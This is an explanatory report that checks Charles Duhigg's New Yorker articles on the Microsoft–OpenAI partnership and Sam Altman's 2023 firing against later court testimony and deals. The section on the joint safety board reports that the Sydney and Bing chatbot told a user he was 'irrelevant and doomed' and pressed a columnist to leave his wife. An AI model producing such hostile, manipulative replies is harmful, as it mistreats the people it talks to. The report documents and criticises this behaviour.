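# Charles Duhigg's New Yorker reporting on OpenAI, Microsoft and tech lobbying, checked against later events

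## What did Duhigg report about Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023?

The American journalist Charles Duhigg published "The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI" in *The New Yorker* on 1 December 2023. It is about Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In October 2024 he followed it with an article on how Silicon Valley learned to lobby. Both covered events that were still unfolding when he wrote, and readers can now check them against court documents, sworn testimony, company announcements and election results up to December 2026.

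Duhigg's 2023 article began as a story about two technology chiefs, Kevin Scott of Microsoft and Mira Murati of OpenAI, and he had spent about six months on it, according to Business Insider's *We now have more details on what the heck happened at OpenAI*. He was finishing it, according to NextDraft's newsletter item *An Open(AI) Marriage*, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Altman was back within five days. Duhigg recast the story to open with the firing but kept the partnership as its subject. The account below is based on news reports about the article, not on its text. Those reports focus mostly on the crisis and omit much of the older material.

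### The companies and the people

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training large AI models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. The caps were high. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in a 2019 email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

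Hood's email is among more than 200 documents read by the Seattle technology site GeekWire. Many were exhibits in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side selected the exhibits, so the record is partial. According to these documents, Microsoft came to the partnership late and with doubts. Amazon's cloud hosted OpenAI until Microsoft won the business in 2016 with what Altman called a $50 million donation of computing over three years. By early 2018, Scott was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that train AI models). In 2019 he looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models and "got very, very worried". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own systems, but Scott and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided to back OpenAI.

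Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, with an option on a second billion, in return for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. The two companies agreed a further deal for up to $2 billion in March 2021 but did not disclose it until January 2023, when Microsoft announced another investment of up to $10 billion. Together these make up the "reported thirteen billion dollars" in Duhigg's opening paragraph.

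Microsoft invested on unusual terms, which Kahn (2023) set out in *The inside story of ChatGPT* from documents he had seen. Once the first investors had their capital back, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and employees would take another 49% until they had earned some $150 billion. After that, their shares and Microsoft's would revert to the nonprofit. Microsoft therefore had a claim on future profits, although newspapers often called it a 49% stake. OpenAI had projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022. Because Microsoft had supplied 85% of the partners' capital under the 2019 agreement, it also had an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure. But it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, so it had no vote when four directors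 decided to dismiss the chief executive.

One of the four was Helen Toner, an AI policy expert from Georgetown University who had sat on the board since 2021 (Fortune, 2024). The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley. Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer since 2022, and the board made her interim chief executive in Altman's place. Scott was the partnership's main sponsor at Microsoft. He spearheaded the 2019 investment, according to *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead* (Albergotti, 2023). In a podcast interview quoted by TIME, Altman called him "most of the reason" OpenAI had wanted to work with Microsoft.

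By 2023 Scott's priority was the copilot, Microsoft's name for the AI assistants it builds into its products. The first was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers and ran on an OpenAI model called Codex. In March 2023 Microsoft announced a Copilot for Word, Excel and Outlook that could summarise long emails and draft text (Hadero, 2023, *Microsoft is adding an A.I. Copilot to its office software*). Microsoft added a Copilot to Windows in September.

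### A method of release, and an interruption

The article's subheading summarizes Duhigg's argument: the companies had "honed a protocol for releasing artificial intelligence ambitiously but safely", and then OpenAI's board wrecked their plans. The protocol centered on incremental deployment, in which a company releases a product to a small group of users and fixes the problems that appear before admitting a larger group. The rationale is that nobody can foresee in a laboratory every way people will use or misuse a model, so contact with real users is part of making it safe. This belief is also convenient for a company that wants to start selling. A developer who holds it will release earlier than one who waits for proof of safety, but more gradually than one who releases to everyone at once.

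The Office Copilot is a fair example of the practice. Microsoft gave it to just 20 businesses at first and planned to serve companies before consumers, according to a Verge report copied on the site TechYes. A Microsoft executive said in the report that the company was building very fast, "but we pause and we learn a lot".

Microsoft had a recent reason to pause. In February 2023, the new chatbot in its search engine, Bing, had produced demands that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose leave his wife. TIME reported that Scott called the conversation an "outlier" and had engineers change the code to shut off such exchanges. The episode can count for or against the method. Microsoft found a fault in use and corrected it quickly, but a columnist had encountered it before the company's own testers had dealt with it.

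ChatGPT's release is harder to describe as gradual. According to Kahn, OpenAI did begin with a small group of testers, who were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about. The company then tried to build expert chatbots but lacked the data, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT to the public almost as a last resort. More than a million people tried it within five days. Widening a release step by step requires some control over how many people use it, and OpenAI clearly had not expected that many.

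Duhigg presented the firing as the event that upset this arrangement. He opens with a phone call in which an OpenAI executive warns Microsoft that the board will announce Altman's dismissal within twenty minutes. Some people at Microsoft came to call the next five days the "Turkey-Shoot Clusterfuck", a nickname that Business Insider highlighted. The Indian news agency IANS put more weight on the board's intentions, saying in *How OpenAI fired Sam Altman while blindsiding Satya Nadella* (Lokmat Times, 2023) that the directors had deliberately excluded Microsoft. When Nadella called D'Angelo for an explanation, D'Angelo only repeated the board's public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Several people at Microsoft thought the decision "mind-bogglingly stupid" and feared that it could destroy OpenAI.

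Microsoft's executives then worked out their options on a video call. The same agency report, in The Statesman's *ChatGPT is now more direct and less verbose in its responses*, lists three. Plan A was to support Murati as interim chief and work with her to see whether the board would reverse its decision or at least explain it. Plan B was to use Microsoft's leverage to get Altman reappointed and some of the directors replaced. Plan C was to hire Altman and his most talented colleagues, in effect rebuilding OpenAI inside Microsoft.

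Duhigg's account of the board's reasons came from a source "familiar" with the events, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* retells it in most detail. Toner had co-written a paper, "Decoding Intentions", which associated the release of ChatGPT with "frantic corner-cutting" in the industry and praised a competitor, Anthropic, for holding back its own chatbot. Altman confronted her about it, then spoke to other directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them to the others as favouring her removal. They no longer trusted him, and they thought a company with OpenAI's responsibilities could not do without that trust. They also thought that Altman, who had won such contests before, would do everything he could to stop them if he learned of their plan, so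 they agreed to move quickly and take him by surprise.

Duhigg also reported that Altman acknowledged having been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. Altman saw the discussions as ordinary boardroom debate and thought some of the directors were inexperienced and intimidated by their responsibilities.

This part of the article mattered a good deal at the time because almost nobody outside the board knew why it had acted. Columbia Journalism Review described the resulting speculation, including a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that a worrying research development known as Q* might have played a part. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Duhigg's account a "huge scoop" and the first direct insight into the directors' thinking beyond their own statement (Marcus, in *not consistently candid*). That slightly overstated how new it was, since Business Insider pointed out that *The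 New York Times* had already reported the attempt to push Toner out. Duhigg added an account of the separate conversations and what the directors found when they compared them.

### What access showed, and what it may have hidden

Duhigg was already talking to the people concerned when the crisis began, so he did not have to reconstruct it afterward from people who had lawyers and a settled version of events. He reported details that companies rarely put in a press release, such as the twenty minutes' notice, Nadella's fruitless call to D'Angelo and the lettered plans. These show that Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, could learn no more from a director than the public could. The investment newsletter Equity Mates recommended the article for this reason, as an account of Nadella and Scott struggling for information like everybody else.

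The same access probably shaped the point of view. One sentence that IANS quoted moves from Nadella's frustration to the thought that "surely he should have been consulted on such a decision". Duhigg narrates this thought from Nadella's perspective without quoting anyone, so the grievance reads like background fact. Similarly, when describing Plan A, he calls the dismissal the board's "rash move", although whether it was rash was in dispute.

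The directors' side, by contrast, comes from a person "familiar" with what happened. Willison explains how to interpret such wording in *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported*. Information from an anonymous source needs confirming, commonly by several other people who ideally do not know one another. The summaries of Duhigg's article mention a single source for the story of Altman and the directors. *The New Yorker* is known for its fact-checking, as Marcus remarked, and its checkers may well have consulted others. Even so, a director would have had good reason to tell this story, and the strongest test of it is whether the other directors gave the same account under oath.

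Murati's position was awkward for a different reason. Duhigg had set out to write about her as a designer of the release method, but she became a central figure in the crisis. People in that position often withhold the most sensitive details, even after giving many interviews.

According to Murati's own notes from 2022, which surfaced in Musk's lawsuit, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before the next investment. An accurate history of the partnership could focus on its careful method of release or on the revenue target, but a reporter working mainly from interviews with Scott and Murati would more easily have come away with the first account. The radio programme On the Media complained in 2024, in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, that technology reporters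 repeatedly fall for whatever Silicon Valley is selling. That complaint does not fit Duhigg's pages on the board, which were damaging to Altman. It applies better to his account of the release method, because the people describing the system also ran it.

### What later evidence can test

The article contains reported claims and implied expectations, which need different standards. A reported claim is a statement of fact that Duhigg made in his own voice or credited to a source, and later evidence can confirm or contradict it. An error in a claim he credited to a source counts against him less than one in his own voice, because he may have accurately relayed what a mistaken source told him.

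An implied expectation is something Duhigg never predicted but his framing leads a reader to expect. It calls for more caution than a forecast. A forecaster commits to an outcome, usually with a date or a probability, and can fairly lose credit if it doesn't happen. Duhigg described a strategy that its proponents believed in, without predicting that it would succeed. Editors also often write the subheadings that shape readers' impressions of an article. Hindsight is another risk, because anyone who knows how matters turned out can find some hint of the opposite in a long article and call it a failed prediction. The expectations were also open to doubt when he wrote. Fortune (2023) had observed that September that office workers' uptake of Copilot "remains an open question", since working habits are slow to change. A failed expectation reflects on the confidence of the executives Duhigg listened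 to and on his choice of emphasis, but it does not make his reporting false. By the same reasoning, he earns only modest credit for an expectation that came true.

The reported claims are these:

1. Microsoft had almost no notice. It heard from an OpenAI executive no more than twenty minutes before the public announcement, and the board had left it out on purpose.
2. The board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, after he had misrepresented directors to one another in trying to remove Toner.
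3. Microsoft responded with three plans: to work through Murati, to press for Altman's return and a changed board, and failing that to hire Altman and his colleagues.
4. Microsoft and OpenAI had a careful method for releasing AI, and they followed it. One test is the record of the joint safety board, a committee of staff from both companies whose job was to approve major model releases.

The implied expectations are these:

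5. The partnership would stay central to both companies, with Microsoft relying on OpenAI's models and OpenAI on Microsoft's money and cloud.
6. Gradual releases of Copilot would win over large numbers of users, and would do so safely.

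## Did his account of Altman's firing and of the release safeguards hold up?

### Notice to Microsoft

Duhigg reported that Microsoft got a call at about 11:30 on a Friday morning warning that the announcement would come "within the next twenty minutes", as quoted in OODA Loop's *The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI*. According to court documents that GeekWire read, Murati reached Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman the news at noon, and OpenAI posted its statement immediately afterward. So the call probably came nearer 11:45 than 11:30, and Microsoft had slightly less warning than Duhigg reported.

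Nadella testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, confirming that he had not known about Altman's firing beforehand, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He thought a director should have contacted OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner".

Duhigg also reported that the board had left Microsoft out on purpose. That is harder to prove, but the timing supports it, and the claim holds up. The directors had told Murati the night before, so they could have called Nadella at any point that morning. They feared Altman would organize against them if he found out, and calling his biggest backer would have made that more likely.

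### Why the board acted

Toner has since confirmed much of what Duhigg reported about her paper and Altman's attempt to remove her. Within a week of the article, she told *The Wall Street Journal* that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, but she would not discuss particular incidents (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She gave more detail on a podcast in May 2024, saying that after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

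Toner, the director concerned, described the same episode as Duhigg, but on the record. Her account may not be independent confirmation, since Duhigg never named his source and she is one of the few people it could have been. She also said that when Altman moved against her, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". The quarrel over the paper therefore added to a case the board was already considering, whereas press summaries of Duhigg's article make it look like the origin of that case.

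Those summaries mention none of the older grievances, including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to the depositions that GeekWire read. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner testified that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman answered that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably hadn't emailed them about this one.

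Another grievance was the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman owned it personally, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not share in its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* described this in a 2025 book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, lists it beside two complaints about safety reviews: Altman had told the board that GPT-4 features had passed a review when they had not, and he had not told it about an unapproved test in India.

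Hagey also reported that the case against Altman came partly from his own executives. Murati took her doubts about him to directors, and she, Sutskever and Toner began to document his conduct. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had assembled some seventy pages of Slack messages and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described these memos in an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which the AI commentator thezvi went through in detail in *OpenAI #16*.

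Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive document. They described many smaller incidents: Altman offering the same job to two people, telling contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and dissembling about safety requirements. Any one of these alone might "be greeted with a shrug." Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors nevertheless took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted in such an important role. thezvi, who doesn't trust Altman either, thought the New Yorker article was mostly fair but written to make things look suspicious. That caution seems reasonable, because the strength of the case depends on how many of the incidents a reader accepts.

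Murati's evidence is harder to discount, because she gave it under oath. A lawyer asked whether by the fall of 2023 she had found Altman candid and truthful, and after a long pause she answered "not always". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she also agreed that he had undermined her and had set other executives against one another. This resembles what Duhigg's source said Altman had done with the directors, and Murati was never on the board.

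It also changes Murati's place in the story. She was the interim chief Microsoft hoped to work through, but Toner said her conversations with directors "had been a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam", as quoted by The Verge Today (2026). Toner complained that Murati was then "remarkably passive" and had no interest in telling her own staff about her part in it. By Hagey's account, Murati also joined other executives in giving the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, or they would all quit. She signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him.

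In Duhigg's account, Altman's side was that he had been "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. Farrow and Marantz reported that, on a call after the firing, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality". Altman says he doesn't recall this.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the review's findings that a breakdown of trust had caused the firing, not worries about product safety or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This agrees with Duhigg about why the board fired Altman and with Altman about whether it had to. But the review is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Farrow and Marantz, it concentrated on narrow questions of possible criminality, and OpenAI published no report. Altman believed that every director who joined after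 his return had received an oral briefing on it, but a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Altman had also helped to choose the people in charge of the review. In texts from 21 November 2023 he proposed the new board, with the technology executive Bret Taylor to handle the investigation.

The trial also did not settle whether the directors had judged Altman fairly. Musk runs a competing AI company, and his lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. OpenAI won because of the statute of limitations, according to The American Lawyer (2026).

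Duhigg's second claim is therefore right that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, but it gives an incomplete account of how they lost that trust. Readers who knew only about the quarrel over Toner's paper could easily have agreed with Microsoft that the board had acted rashly. A year of misgivings and seventy pages of messages make the decision look slow. But the directors handled the firing badly. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare, would not explain themselves to the staff or to Microsoft, and lost control of the company within five days. Nadella called their handling of it "amateur city" in court, and it is hard to disagree with him about that.

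### Microsoft's three plans

Emails and texts from that week contain all three plans Duhigg reported, although Microsoft pursued them at the same time rather than one after another.

The first plan was to work through Murati, but by Sunday the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati stayed in contact with Microsoft, and early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", to which he replied, "For real this time?"

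The plan to hire everyone was well advanced by then. On Saturday morning, less than a day after the firing, Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

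Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. This covered their pay and the unvested shares they would lose by leaving. Microsoft was prepared to pay almost twice its $13 billion investment in OpenAI to hire them. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella told the jury. He testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that he feared they would otherwise go to competitors.

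Later evidence adds most to the account of the second plan, to change the board. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman texted with Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. The court released the thread with the names blacked out, and the trial then revealed many of them. Scott's "strong, strong no" was for Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but dropped the suggestion after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

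Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, was "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether the others could accept him too. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board that night.

Nadella defended the exchange at the trial. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them (GeekWire followed the testimony on the court's audio stream). He admitted objecting to Greene and Gordon because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a safety background. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

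Nadella testified that he had never demanded that the board reinstate Altman, whereas Duhigg had reported a plan to use Microsoft's leverage to bring him back. McCauley, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, recalled that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been". Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft had a subsidiary ready and an open offer to OpenAI's entire staff, and so had little need to demand anything. The texts favor Duhigg's account, and his third claim holds. His interviews with Microsoft's executives gave him an accurate picture of their plans more than two years before the court released these messages.

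### The joint safety board

Microsoft described the release safeguards in a policy paper for the British government's AI safety summit, published shortly before the firing. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a new model needed a review before its first release or before it went into another product. For each review, staff prepared a file on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The file could include evaluations by outsiders and the results of adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make the system misbehave. The companies' joint safety board, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed the file, and Microsoft then ran a separate check on the finished product. Microsoft (2023) said that the board's processes dated to 2021 and that GPT-4 was among the models that had gone through them.

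The method Duhigg described was documented, and it was more elaborate than the phrase "incremental deployment" suggests. But Microsoft had already bypassed it with an early version of the same GPT-4.

In the autumn of 2022 Microsoft was testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. On 23 November, a week before ChatGPT came out, one of them posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the replies but found them similar to those other users got three months later, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

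Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, alleged in an interview with Roose (2024) that the joint safety board had not approved the test and that few people knew this. He said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behavior and then did nothing to stop a wider release. He also said that, in general, the safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

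Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, saying the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. The NZ Herald's reprint still carries that denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed itself. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing ran a "small flight", a trial on a limited share of users, which mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later. Shaw had also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" approved Bing's public release in early 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a joint board whose processes dated from 2021. Perhaps the committee changed its name or form in between.

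OpenAI's directors were no better informed. Farrow and Marantz report that McCauley learned of it when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "just kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. That would put more of the blame on Microsoft, but the same report misdates Microsoft's admission by almost two years, so the claim needs better support.

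Bing's public launch followed in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story retold in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft went ahead, at first with a limited group of users. Yusuf Mehdi, its vice president for consumer marketing, defended the approach that month: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites the remark as an example of what was wrong. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns after long ones made the chatbot behave erratically. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* noted that similar faults had been visible the previous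 November.

Microsoft later cited Bing in its policy paper as a model of incremental release, and in part it was. Specialists tested the chatbot repeatedly before the preview, the preview was limited, and Microsoft quickly capped conversations. Semafor, which criticized Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian trial, noted at the time that the company had historically been a leader in AI safety and ethics. But incremental release only makes a product safer if the company acts on what the first users report. Users in the Indian trial reported that the chatbot was hostile, and it was still hostile when a larger group used it in February.

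By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later found that it had approved only one. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. These allegations suggest that Altman treated the reviews as an obstacle and that the directors could not rely on him to tell them whether one had taken place, but neither proves that OpenAI released anything without the required review.

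On this evidence, the fourth claim is only half right. The companies had a careful method, and Microsoft used parts of it for Bing, but it skipped the required review at least once, as it now admits. Duhigg could have read about the complaints from India in the press by February 2023, although the missing approval did not become public until six months after his article. More seriously, he presented the board's decision as an interruption to a responsible partnership, when lapses in that partnership's safety reviews were among the reasons the directors had stopped trusting Altman.

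## What became of the partnership and of the Copilot strategy?

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did not change when Altman returned in November 2023. Microsoft remained OpenAI's only cloud provider and the only outside company licensed to sell its models. This exclusivity gradually narrowed and ended in April 2026. By then, each company was making large deals with the other's competitors.

### How exclusivity ended

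The companies first loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build data centers with partners including SoftBank and Oracle. The same day, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the work before going to another cloud (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. In the same agreement, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

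Microsoft gave up little that affected its sales. Through 2030, it could still put OpenAI's models in products like Copilot, and the two companies would keep sharing revenue with each other. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, would run only on Azure.

OpenAI needed a bigger concession from Microsoft later that year. It wanted to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and a SoftBank-led investment depended on completing this by the end of 2025. Microsoft had no say on the board, where its executive Michael Wetter testified that it had "zero voting rights." But Wetter also confirmed that Microsoft's veto over "Major Decisions" in the 2019 agreement covered the conversion, according to court documents GeekWire read.

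This explains how Microsoft could be helpless in November 2023 and powerful two years later. Its veto evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive, but it let Microsoft block the one transaction OpenAI most needed. A board seat would have given Microsoft a say in many more questions, but only one vote on each.

On 11 September 2025 the companies announced a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI (2025) disclosed only that it was non-binding and that they were still negotiating the final contract. According to the court filings, the memorandum gave them 45 days to finish and set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%. Microsoft's bankers, Morgan Stanley, had valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers, Goldman Sachs, had valued it at $353 billion. The lower valuation probably suited Microsoft, because its old claim on profits was capped at a dollar amount, which would convert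 into a larger share of a less valuable company.

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025 and made the charity that had once controlled OpenAI a minority shareholder. Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation, down from 32.5% before new investors diluted its stake, which was now worth roughly $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's profits from the stake were no longer capped, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could also sell products other than its API on any cloud.

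The new contract also changed the AGI clause. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from later models. Microsoft, which had no vote on the board, could therefore have lost its supplier just when its investment was most successful. The October terms require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration, and Microsoft's license to models and products runs through 2032 even if the panel confirms AGI. Verification would still end the revenue share. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

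Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power, though these were far above what was used to train the leading models of the time.

Within a week, OpenAI used its own new freedom to sign a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services. A bigger deal with Amazon, on 27 February 2026, led to the dispute. Amazon would invest $50 billion, and its cloud would be the only outside cloud to offer Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. The October terms had kept API products on Azure but let other products run on any cloud, so OpenAI and Microsoft now had to decide whether Frontier was an API product.

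The argument depended on whether a service is "stateless". With a stateless API, the customer's software sends everything the model needs with each request, and the server keeps nothing afterward. An AI agent that works for hours has to keep track of what its tools returned, wait for a person's approval and resume after an interruption. OpenAI and Amazon planned a "stateful" runtime environment that would store the information needed for this on Amazon's cloud. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that Azure had exclusive rights to the stateless API, but those rights did not cover a runtime environment. Azure would still handle the individual calls to the models.

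By 18 March, Microsoft was considering a lawsuit, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Carey, 2026). "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it," an unnamed Microsoft insider told the newspaper, as quoted by TechSpot. Microsoft's position was weaker than that sounds, because on the day of the Amazon deal it had joined OpenAI in stating that Azure remained the exclusive provider of "stateless OpenAI APIs", a narrower phrase than the "API products" of October. The threat may have been mainly a bargaining move, and talks were continuing, according to BTW Media's chronology.

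OpenAI and Microsoft settled the matter by ending the exclusivity. Under the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's license, which still runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and new products normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, a change that removed most of what was left of the AGI clause. Microsoft disclosed neither the percentage nor the cap, so outsiders cannot tell which side got the better bargain.

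Musk's lawsuit could still have upset these arrangements. He was seeking up to $134 billion in damages, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and Microsoft was a co-defendant. OpenAI won, which left the recapitalization and Microsoft's shares in place. But the case was decided on the statute of limitations, so it did not settle whether the charity had received a fair price for giving up control.

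### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI grew even as the contract between them loosened. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, the year to June, a figure reported from its annual filing in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI But Keeps Profit Margins Hidden* (Prior, 2026). That was about 7.3% of its total revenue of $331.8 billion, as given in Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026). In the following quarter, to September 2026, Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI, which *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports was more than it took in from Xbox or from search and advertising. The $10 billion was about 11% of the $92.3 billion total in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, and two-thirds more than it took in from OpenAI in the average quarter of fiscal 2026.

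The $24.1 billion covers everything OpenAI bought from Microsoft, mostly computing, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. It excludes what other customers pay Microsoft for Copilot or for OpenAI's models on Azure, so it understates how much of Microsoft's business uses OpenAI's technology. It also excludes gains on Microsoft's OpenAI shares, which added $5.0 billion to the year's net income.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business alone is much higher, at "around 70%" by a Bloomberg estimate that Corden (2026) discusses in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. 杨 explains the calculation in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*. Nadella had said that AI revenue was running at $37 billion a year by the end of March 2026. From that figure and its growth rate of 123%, Bloomberg estimated AI revenue at about $34 billion for the whole fiscal year. The $24.1 billion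 from OpenAI is 71% of that. Microsoft has not published the full-year total, so "more than half" is a safer claim than 70%.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, foresaw something like this in 2019. In the email in which she mocked OpenAI's profit cap, she noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from any capped return on its investment. She could not have known how profitable the business would be, and investors still don't know, because Microsoft does not disclose its margin on sales to OpenAI. At the end of June, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to a quarter of the year's sales to OpenAI. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, wanted to know how much of the $24.1 billion came from cloud services and how much from the revenue share, and said that a larger share from services would make him think better of the business.

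Microsoft depends on OpenAI for future sales as well. At the end of June 2026, its commercial customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of services it had yet to deliver, 84% more than a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, the increase was 25%. Microsoft (2026) reported these figures on its July earnings call, where it also stressed that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers that do not build frontier models.

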